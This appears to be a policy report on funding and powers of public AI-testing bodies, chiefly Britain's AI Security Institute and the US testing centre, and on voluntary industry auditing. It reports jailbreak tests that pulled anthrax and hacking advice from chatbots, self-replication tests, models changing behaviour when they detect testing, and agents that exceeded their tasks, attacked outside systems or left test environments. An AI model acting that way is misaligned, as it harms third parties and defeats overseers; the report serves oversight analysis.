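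A related objection is that people who depend on a science agency for grants are unlikely to question whether the science should go ahead. ELSI researchers did criticise particular uses of genetics, sometimes harshly. But ELSI was funded from the genome budget, so a scholar who persuaded Congress to shrink the project would also have shrunk ELSI's funding.

Defenders can point to a series of recommendations and laws on genetic discrimination. In 1993 a task force created by the working group recommended that health insurers not use genetic information to deny coverage. In 1995 the working group and a breast cancer coalition published more detailed recommendations. A 1996 health insurance law limited how group health plans could use genetic information. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which applies to health insurers and employers but not to life, disability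 or long-term care insurers.

ELSI probably deserves part of the credit, since it had produced definitions and draft proposals before legislators needed them. But patients' groups and Francis Collins, the head of NIH's genome institute, also campaigned for the 2008 law, which passed 13 years after the first bill. In 2014 Jean McEwen and other NIH staff, who knew the programme well but were judging their own work, concluded that ELSI research had significantly affected genetic research, medicine and public policy.

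ELSI therefore had some influence, despite the complaint that it had none. That influence depended on people with authority, such as doctors who write guidelines or members of Congress with a bill, because ELSI's grant recipients could not inspect a laboratory or stop an experiment.

NIH's ELSI programme also continued after the Human Genome Project ended in 2003, because the 1993 law tied its 5 per cent to NIH's genome research body rather than to the project. The Energy Department's smaller programme had no such protection. Its money came from the department's human genome budget, and it faded as that work ended.

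### The weaker version for nanotechnology

Congress tried something similar for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 authorised about $3.7 billion over four years and required research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns. Agencies had to combine this work with the laboratory research and seek the public's views, for example through citizens' panels. The Act did not reserve a fixed share of the money for any of this.

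The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university science, responded in 2005 by setting up two research centres, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each received roughly $5 million to $6 million for its first five years. The Arizona centre placed social scientists and philosophers in laboratories for weeks to ask engineers about their choices as they made them. Some engineers changed their materials or how they disposed of waste as a result. In 2008 the centre also helped run citizens' panels in six places around the country.

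This went further than most ELSI grants because it reached researchers while they could still easily change a design. It was also easier to end, because work on social effects had no reserved share of funding and had to compete for money each time. The foundation renewed both centres once, and their funding stopped in the mid-2010s while federal nanotechnology research continued.

### What 3 per cent would buy for AI

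Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2023 put AI research and development spending by US civilian agencies at $1.7 billion in fiscal 2022. Three per cent of that is $51 million a year and 5 per cent is $85 million. Either sum would exceed the old technology assessment office's last budget, adjusted for inflation, and could pay for a great deal of independent research.

A share of public research spending would do much less for oversight of frontier AI, because companies do most of the work on frontier models with their own money. The amount would rise with government spending, whatever the companies were doing, and would give nobody access to their systems.

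AI companies could easily afford a fee like the one the NRC charges nuclear plants. Collecting as much as the NRC does in a year would take about 0.14 per cent of the $581.7 billion that companies worldwide invested in AI in 2025. Imposing one would be harder. The NRC can bill nuclear plants because they cannot legally run without a licence, and the United States has no comparable licence for frontier models, although some proposals would license the auditors who check them.

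## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain does not require a licence for frontier models either, but since 2023 it has funded a public body to test them, often before their release. Business Standard describes this body, the AI Security Institute, as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Its American counterpart is much smaller and will receive about $10 million this year. The institute's staff know how to break a model's safeguards, and most leading developers let them test their models this way. The institute has no power to block a release or to make a developer cooperate.

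### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Part of the taskforce's job was to help Britain build and use such systems. The next month Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound consequences for jobs, government and national security. A New York Times profile in The Indian Express traces the institute to this meeting, although the government had already announced the taskforce's funding.

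The taskforce soon concentrated on safety. In November 2023 Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park and announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced systems, carry out safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

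Britain funded its AI testers in response to warnings, many of them from the companies it wanted to test. It did so without an accident like Three Mile Island, which had forced the American nuclear regulator to act.

Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, rather than bias or free speech. This narrowed its remit, since the 2023 plan had included biased outputs and effects on democracy. The institute's work still covered the risk of AI escaping human control. Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

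Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister on 20 July 2026 and broke up the science department, which had housed the institute. He moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister (*Machinery of Government changes*, Cabinet Office, 2026). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

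The institute has survived one change of party and two changes of prime minister, which is more than many foresight units have survived. But three years is a short time, and all three prime ministers wanted Britain to lead on AI safety. No law establishes the institute, so a prime minister who lost interest could close it as quickly as the US defence secretary closed the Office of Net Assessment.

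### How much money it has

The published sums for the institute look inconsistent, mostly because they cover different periods.

| Sum | Published | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | April 2023 | Initial money for the taskforce |
| £240 million | 2025 | Funding for future years |
| £66 million | On the institute's website in 2026 | One financial year |
| £360 million | May 2026 | Total government backing |
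| £120 million | October 2026 | Additional money, with no period given |

At the AI Security Institute's own figure of £66 million a year, £240 million would last a little over three and a half years. That fits the government's 2025 spending review, which set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four. At the same rate, £360 million would last about five and a half years, roughly from the Bletchley summit to the spring of 2029, when those day-to-day budgets end. The £360 million is therefore probably the total for the institute's past and planned years, which would make it much more than the institute has spent so far.

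Adding the £240 million to the extra £120 million of October 2026 also gives £360 million, but this is a coincidence, because the £360 million figure appeared five months before the government announced the extra money. The institute's yearly budget will rise to about £106 million if it receives the new money over three years, or to £90 million if it receives it over five.

Even £66 million (about $88 million) is roughly twice what Congress's technology assessment office received in its last full year, adjusted for inflation. But it is less than a tenth of the American nuclear regulator's budget, and about one dollar for every $6,600 that companies worldwide invested in AI in 2025. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers, which would be expensive to rent.

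The new money was part of a larger package in the October 2026 budget, which followed several incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four main sums for security:

- £165 million for protection against biological threats, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
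- £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in important computer systems
- £60 million for AI tools to defend against cyberattacks

These add up to £415 million, but most of it pays for defending Britain against attacks, and much less goes to finding out what developers are building. Professional Security's *Budget comments* mentions another £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, which is closer to oversight. The Treasury also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

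The Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This saves public money but also gives both developers a way to influence a public laboratory, if only because the lab would have to replace any credits they withdrew.

Technology companies wanted the institute to have more money. *Budget Bytes*, by the British technology trade association techUK, records that the association had used its own budget submission to ask for the increase. Companies get expert testing from the institute at little cost and can ignore its advice, so they have little reason to oppose it. They might be less supportive if it could delay their products.

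### How it gets staff and access

Governments struggle to hire frontier AI specialists because companies pay much more. The institute pays outside the ordinary civil service scales, up to £145,000 a year for staff below the senior leaders. Many of its staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars, and some describe the job as a "tour of duty". The salary alone can't explain why they joined. The work is probably another attraction, since an employee of one developer would seldom get to test a rival's unreleased model.

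Several of the institute's leaders came from companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, who ran OpenAI's governance team, became the institute's chief technology officer. Adam Beaumont, the interim director until 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

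This experience makes the institute much better at its job, but it also creates conflicts of interest. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his shares after joining, and the company's value may since have risen more than 200-fold. Staff who hope to return to a developer may also hesitate to embarrass it, a subtler problem that selling shares does not solve. Moving between posts helps keep nuclear inspectors independent, but a short stint at the institute could make staff less independent if they leave for a company whose models they used to test.

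The institute also has unusually direct access to the prime minister. Leung was both its technology chief and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, then gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 29 November the institute's leaders wrote to Burnham, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it but stressing that they were highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

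The institute gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers, who also benefit. In the 2023 plan, the science department argued that only governments could run some national security tests, because they require very sensitive knowledge. A developer that wants to know whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon may therefore learn more from the institute than from its own staff. The institute's approval could also reassure customers, though the department said from the start that the institute would not declare any system safe.

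### One test, from access to repair

The institute runs two main kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make a model help with something its developer has told it to refuse. For some capability tests, developers let the institute switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that the results reflect the model's ability rather than the filters.

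The New York Times watched a safeguard test in the spring of 2026. Four experts asked a chatbot to help them make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave detailed instructions. The newspaper did not name the chatbot.

In another test, the same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The time matters because a safeguard that withstands experts for days will deter many more people than one that fails in minutes. The team tells the developer what it found, and the developer tries to fix the weakness and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

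AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute had found "a large number" of weaknesses that developers fixed before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the institute has more direct influence on products than any of the parliamentary offices. But neither Narayan nor the institute has published a list of the weaknesses and fixes, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the problems were, how many remain, or whether the companies would have found them anyway.

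### What the tests have found

In December 2025 the institute published its first public summary of two years of testing, covering more than 30 systems. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid progress in every area it tested:

- **Cyberattacks:** Models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete a task meant for someone with ten years' experience.
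- **Software:** The best models completed more than 40 per cent of tasks that take a person at least an hour, compared with under 5 per cent in late 2023.
- **Biology:** On open questions, the best models scored up to 60 per cent higher than people with doctorates. The experts averaged 38 per cent, so this means a score of about 61 per cent.
- **Safeguards:** The testers found weaknesses in every system. However, between two models released six months apart, the expert effort needed to break certain safeguards rose 40-fold.

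One biology experiment asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, and compared those who used AI with others who had only the internet. The AI group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one. Odds differ from probability, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, just over half of the AI group would have. The experiment tested only written plans, and carrying out such work also takes practical skill.

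The institute also tested whether models could copy themselves to other computers, an ability that might help them escape human control. The success rate on simplified versions of this task rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The institute had not seen any model try this without instructions.

The institute published results faster in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it published its results six days after the announcement. It reported that Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

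The testers also gave it a harder exercise, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which they estimated would take a person 20 hours. The Decoder reports that the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. A simulation cannot show exactly how a model would fare against a real company's security team, but it is much closer to a real attack than a set of separate puzzles.

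The institute also estimated that by late 2025 the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of under five months, or more than fivefold growth a year, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Newer models were improving faster still.

These estimates are uncertain because the AI Security Institute is running out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it acknowledged that its suite had only six tasks lasting eight hours or more. It limited how much text each model could process per attempt, because success rates were otherwise too high to calculate a trend. The institute will therefore have to spend part of any future budget on harder tests to keep measuring the same thing.

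Testing such capable models is risky. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise with open internet access and some safeguards off, agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs and targeted real people and organisations. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* found that no harm resulted. The institute's staff stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had set up monitoring to catch it as it happened. The institute has since tightened its controls and plans an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The institute deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing failure, but as a public tester it needs to be at least as careful as the companies it tests.

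### What it cannot see or require

The institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for decisions to release models. In January 2026, an MP asked ministers what they could do to delay or ban a model that the institute judged likely to help people make weapons of mass destruction, according to Parallel Parliament. The institute could do little except warn the developer, ministers and perhaps the public. A warning from a respected body might persuade a careful company, but a careless one could release the model anyway.

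The institute also has incomplete information about developers. The New York Times reported that companies do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their leading models, although the institute says it has privileged access to their "development approaches". Both may be true if companies discuss their safety methods but not their training data and techniques.

This makes the test results harder to interpret. A model may behave well because it is safe, or because it recognises the test and changes its behaviour, a problem the institute studies. Knowing how the company trained the model would help tell which explanation is right.

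Testing before release can also come too late. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before selling them. They may never sell some of them, and a promise to share models before public release does not cover a model that stays private. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the institute's November letter, the institute is concerned that governments could face a long delay before learning about models used internally.

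Much of the institute's own work is also secret. It shares some findings only with certain government agencies and companies, and its December 2025 report did not compare named developers. The details of weapons tests could help an attacker, which is a good reason to hide them, but secrecy about which companies cooperate is harder to justify. When an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had shared their latest models before release, Narayan replied that the government would not give a "running commentary", as Parallel Parliament records. Voters therefore cannot tell which developers refuse to take part.

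Parliament has also had trouble getting a meeting with the institute. A House of Commons committee studying AI's effect on jobs asked for one in July 2026 but heard nothing definite until September. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that members would be away on the date offered. The delay coincided with a change of prime minister and a security incident, but the German assessment office holds monthly meetings and could hardly ignore members of parliament for so long.

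### The White House request

In September 2026 the institute temporarily lost early access to some of the most important American models. Its new director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not shared Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to certain US organisations. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

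On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two more GPT-6 models. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

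The administration wanted American systems to be secure before foreign partners received the models. This is reasonable, because a model that can find unknown software flaws is dangerous until somebody repairs them. But a long review would defeat the purpose of early testing, because once a model is on sale, potential attackers can start looking for weaknesses on the same day as the institute.

A US official said reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is consistent with the institute having had access in the past, if American agencies had always gone first. But Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy. The request was awkward for Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week arguing that the institute should play a leading role in AI safety. British officials played down the effect and said the two countries were still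 working closely together.

The Daily Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position and developers could again share models before release. Neither the administration nor the companies immediately confirmed this to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced in October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so the announcement alone did not show that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in Politico's report, had resumed sharing.

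The dispute was public for less than three weeks, and there is no evidence that it caused the institute to miss a serious danger. But it showed that the institute's early access to American models depends on the White House as well as on developers. Narayan acknowledged the problem in The Indian Express, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

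### Plans for a British law

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do this.

Ministers have mostly defended the voluntary system. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would receive statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a minister in the science department, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This makes sense for an AI tool that reads hospital scans, because a medical regulator understands the risks. It works less well for a general-purpose model that might help with both cyberattacks and biology research, since no single regulator is responsible for the model itself.

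The government's position softened after the institute's own security incident. In August 2026 Narayan still defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a legal requirement, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Burnham has since put international agreement first. He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks, though he has conceded that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit that November. The institute has promised draft industry standards, which would also be voluntary.

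A separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for essential services and data centres and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It might limit the damage from an AI-assisted attack, but it would not require AI developers to submit their models for testing.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point out that developers already give the institute unreleased models and switch off filters for it. A company facing a legal duty might hand over only what its lawyers thought necessary. That risk is a good reason to design a law carefully, but the voluntary approach does not help with a developer that refuses to cooperate. Parliament could require early testing of the most capable models and still let companies share more voluntarily.

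Parliament could also put the institute on a statutory footing without creating new duties for companies. Such a law would make the institute harder for a future prime minister to close, and could require it to report regularly to Parliament.

Neither step would fully protect British access from decisions in Washington. Britain could ban the sale of an untested model, but if the US government told the developer not to share it, the developer would have to choose between disobeying its own government and leaving the British market. Britain's market is much smaller than America's, so the developer would probably leave.

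## The US centre for testing AI models

Most frontier AI developers are American companies, so the US government could insist on testing their models much more easily than Britain could, but it spends far less on testing. Its testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, and Congress gives the centre about $10 million a year. Developers cooperate voluntarily, as they do in Britain. During 2026 the centre lost two directors and stopped publishing its results, while the president asked Congress to more than double its budget.

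### Three names since 2023

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, it was meant to lead American efforts on AI safety and trust, partly by evaluating advanced models. Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it, but no law required them to.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials said that dropping the word "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. The centre's daily work changed much less. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to write the centre into law, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the two versions had "many of the same functions". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reports that the staff kept testing frontier models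 throughout. The centre also began comparing Chinese models with leading American ones, and in late 2025 it published a report on those from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

The centre's current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, uses the president's preferred term. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The order does not seem to have changed the work. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency updated the day after the order, still describes research, testing, evaluation, guidelines and standards. The centre may get a fourth name, since Obernolte's bill would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

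The renaming in 2025 may have helped the centre survive, by letting the new administration keep its predecessor's testers while presenting them as something different. The same administration closed the team that wrote *Global Trends*.

### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI but allowed "up to" $10 million of it for the centre, so NIST could give the centre less.

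The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, which brings its resources for 2026 to about $15 million. Congress created the fund in 2017 to help agencies replace old computer systems. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*, the fund has favoured full repayment since May 2025. If the centre has to repay its loan in full, the loan will only bring forward spending from later budgets.

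Comparisons with Britain's institute also vary depending on whether they count the loan. The British budget is almost nine times what Congress gives the American centre, but about six times the centre's total with the loan included.

The centre is tiny by the measures used for other bodies. Its $10 million budget equals about one dollar for every $58,000 that companies worldwide invested in AI in 2025. It is about one per cent of the nuclear regulator's budget and less than a third of what Congress's technology assessment office received in its last full year, adjusted for inflation. The centre's budget has stayed flat while corporate investment in AI has risen sharply.

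According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the president's request for fiscal 2027 would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million but cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14 per cent. The extra money would pay for testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, studying Chinese models and tracking the progress of AI. It would also support the "global adoption of American AI", so the centre would be promoting the industry whose products it tests. The old Atomic Energy Commission had a more severe form of this conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

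The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered up to $15 million, but part of that would have to pay for grants on AI chip security and on ways to verify where the chips are, so the testers would gain less than the full amount. Its report also asks NIST for a security framework covering AI systems and guidance on open-source models, both within 180 days.

No 2027 figure is final. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026), and a stopgap law funds the government until 11 December. The table compares the sums under discussion.

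| Yearly sum for the centre | Origin | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Spending laws for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Received |
| About $5 million | Modernisation fund loan, over two years | Possibly repayable |
| Up to $15 million | House committee's spending bill for 2027 | Not law |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill, for 2027 to 2032 | Approved in committee only |
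| $28 million | President's request for 2027 | A request |
| $100 million | Obernolte's proposed amendment | Withdrawn |

### Why the bill stopped at $20 million

Like Britain's institute, the centre has no basis in statute. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would give it one. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

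The $20 million in the bill comes from a House rule, and nobody has presented it as an estimate of what the work costs. Transformer reports that the rule stops a new bill from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which for the centre is $20 million. The bill only authorises spending, and the appropriations committees would still decide the yearly sum. Appropriators can therefore limit what another committee authorises as well as what the centre receives each year.

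Accounts of the committee meeting differ slightly. Transformer's sources said the rule stopped larger amendments before members could formally introduce them. But Roll Call reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million a year, calling $20 million "insufficient", and then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, also wanted more money but warned against a sum that would delay the bill later. Obernolte probably wanted the larger figure on record without risking the bill.

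A serious incident the following month did not change the centre's funding. OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that supplies AI tools. At a hearing the next day, Obernolte said that the centre would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that it needed more money to attract experts.

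Obernolte has not published a costing for the $100 million, which is more than Britain's institute spends in a year. But his wider plans would give the centre extra work, such as licensing private auditors. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, which could matter as much as the money for a testing body. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove this limit but withdrew it too.

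### The centre's year

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. It was reasonable to object that Burns would be testing a former employer's models, but the White House could have raised this before his appointment, and Britain's institute accepts similar conflicts of interest.

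Chris Fall took over, stayed a few months and resigned. The head of NIST has since doubled as the centre's acting director.

In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no reason. The testing apparently continued, so the removal does not prove that the agreements had ended, but outsiders lost a simple way to check which companies had promised access.

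On 2 June Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. It directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order ruled out compulsory licensing or approval.

The administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments that month. By August members of Congress were asking why, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Stopping publication damaged public knowledge more than any of the year's other changes. The centre had no power over developers, so publishing was its main way of influencing anyone outside the government.

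Around the same time, the administration made its most important decisions yet about particular models. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre played only a marginal part in these decisions. Its staff seem to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access.

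Elected leaders and their appointees should make such decisions, since testers have no mandate to weigh trade or diplomacy against safety. Worryingly, the test results seem to have had little influence. Outsiders cannot be sure, because advisers may have relied on the results in private. But a body that publishes nothing and attends few of the decisive meetings has little chance to correct officials who are mistaken.

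Transformer also notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found, and none from the American centre. Companies choose what to include in such documents, however, and the centre may have reported problems confidentially. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because the centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Limited funding and staffing are more plausible explanations, since the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

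In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who stayed anonymous to protect people still working there.

### The case for moving closer to the president

Kratsios has argued for a narrower centre that concentrates on standards, which NIST knows how to write. At the January hearing he backed putting the centre into law and said that good standards would help AI spread through many industries. A hospital or bank that cannot test a model itself can still ask whether the seller followed a recognised method. Standards are also less likely than test results to cause disputes with a company or a minister, which might help the centre last.

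Writing a good standard for testing frontier models requires a lot of testing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older methods check whether the agent made the right booking, but it may have made a serious mistake along the way, which a tester will find only by examining every step. There is still no standard way of doing this, even for simple tasks. If a centre stopped testing, it would soon be writing standards based on the previous generation of models.

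The administration's other argument is national security. The intelligence agencies know things about weapons and foreign hackers that NIST does not. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October to coordinate federal work on AI. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force reports directly to the president and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump has also asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks.

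Security justifies keeping some findings secret, but not ending publication altogether, as the British institute's reports show. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that treating safety as a security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Supporters of the informal link to the White House say it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, since being part of NIST did not get the centre into the meetings about Mythos, and the president has already asked for a larger budget. But critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes that hard to detect, because no public document lists who may see or change a report. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment is a cautionary example, because its influence depended on who was defence secretary.

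A law establishing the centre would make it harder to abolish and might attract good staff, but that alone would not have stopped most of what happened in 2026. To prevent a repeat, Congress would also need to protect the director from sudden dismissal and require the centre to publish at least a summary of its results.

Some members of Congress want to move the centre out of NIST. Obernolte's bill calls for a study of doing so, and others have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War (the administration's name for Defense) or State. One reason is that NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that goal can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience of handling nuclear secrets, but it also has computing agreements with AI companies, so moving the centre there would replace one conflict of interest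 with another.

### The White House accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They signed it after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond their test environments. The two-page accord sets out four layers of protection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

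Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for signs that they might help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. An internal team, and then an outside auditor or evaluator, should check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board should then receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

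The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It also had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed some with the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
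- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Auditors may also start work a month before the companies have minimum standards to audit against, although a good auditor could use that month to point out what the standards should cover.

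### Whether private auditors can replace public testers

Private auditing has advantages. Auditing firms can pay more than the government and hire faster, and the AI companies bear the cost. An auditor with a long contract might also learn more about a developer's routines than a public tester who sees each model for a few weeks. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has said that both large developers and safety advocates already support outside auditing.

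The main weakness is that the company chooses its auditor. The nuclear regulator is also funded largely by fees from the firms it inspects, but a power company that dislikes its inspectors cannot hire a different regulator. An AI developer can limit an evaluator's access or stop using it, as the Associated Press points out, so an auditor that needs the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree standards among themselves.

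An audit under the accord also checks only whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a developer could pass with controls designed for the wrong danger. The auditors send their reports to the company's own board. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what government testing is for if companies have their own evaluators and hire outside ones. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, partly answers this in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, arguing that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The British government made a similar case for its own institute in 2023.

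In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have the centre license and supervise private auditors, called "independent verification organisations". The largest developers would have to use one, but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST, while keeping it in the Commerce Department.

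To do this well, the centre would need people who could repeat some of an auditor's tests and notice what the auditor had missed. Otherwise it could only check qualifications and paperwork. Licensed auditors would save the government from testing everything itself, but it would still need the same skills. The accord creates the auditors but no licensing system, so for now no public body is responsible for checking their work.

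### Two ways to make checks compulsory

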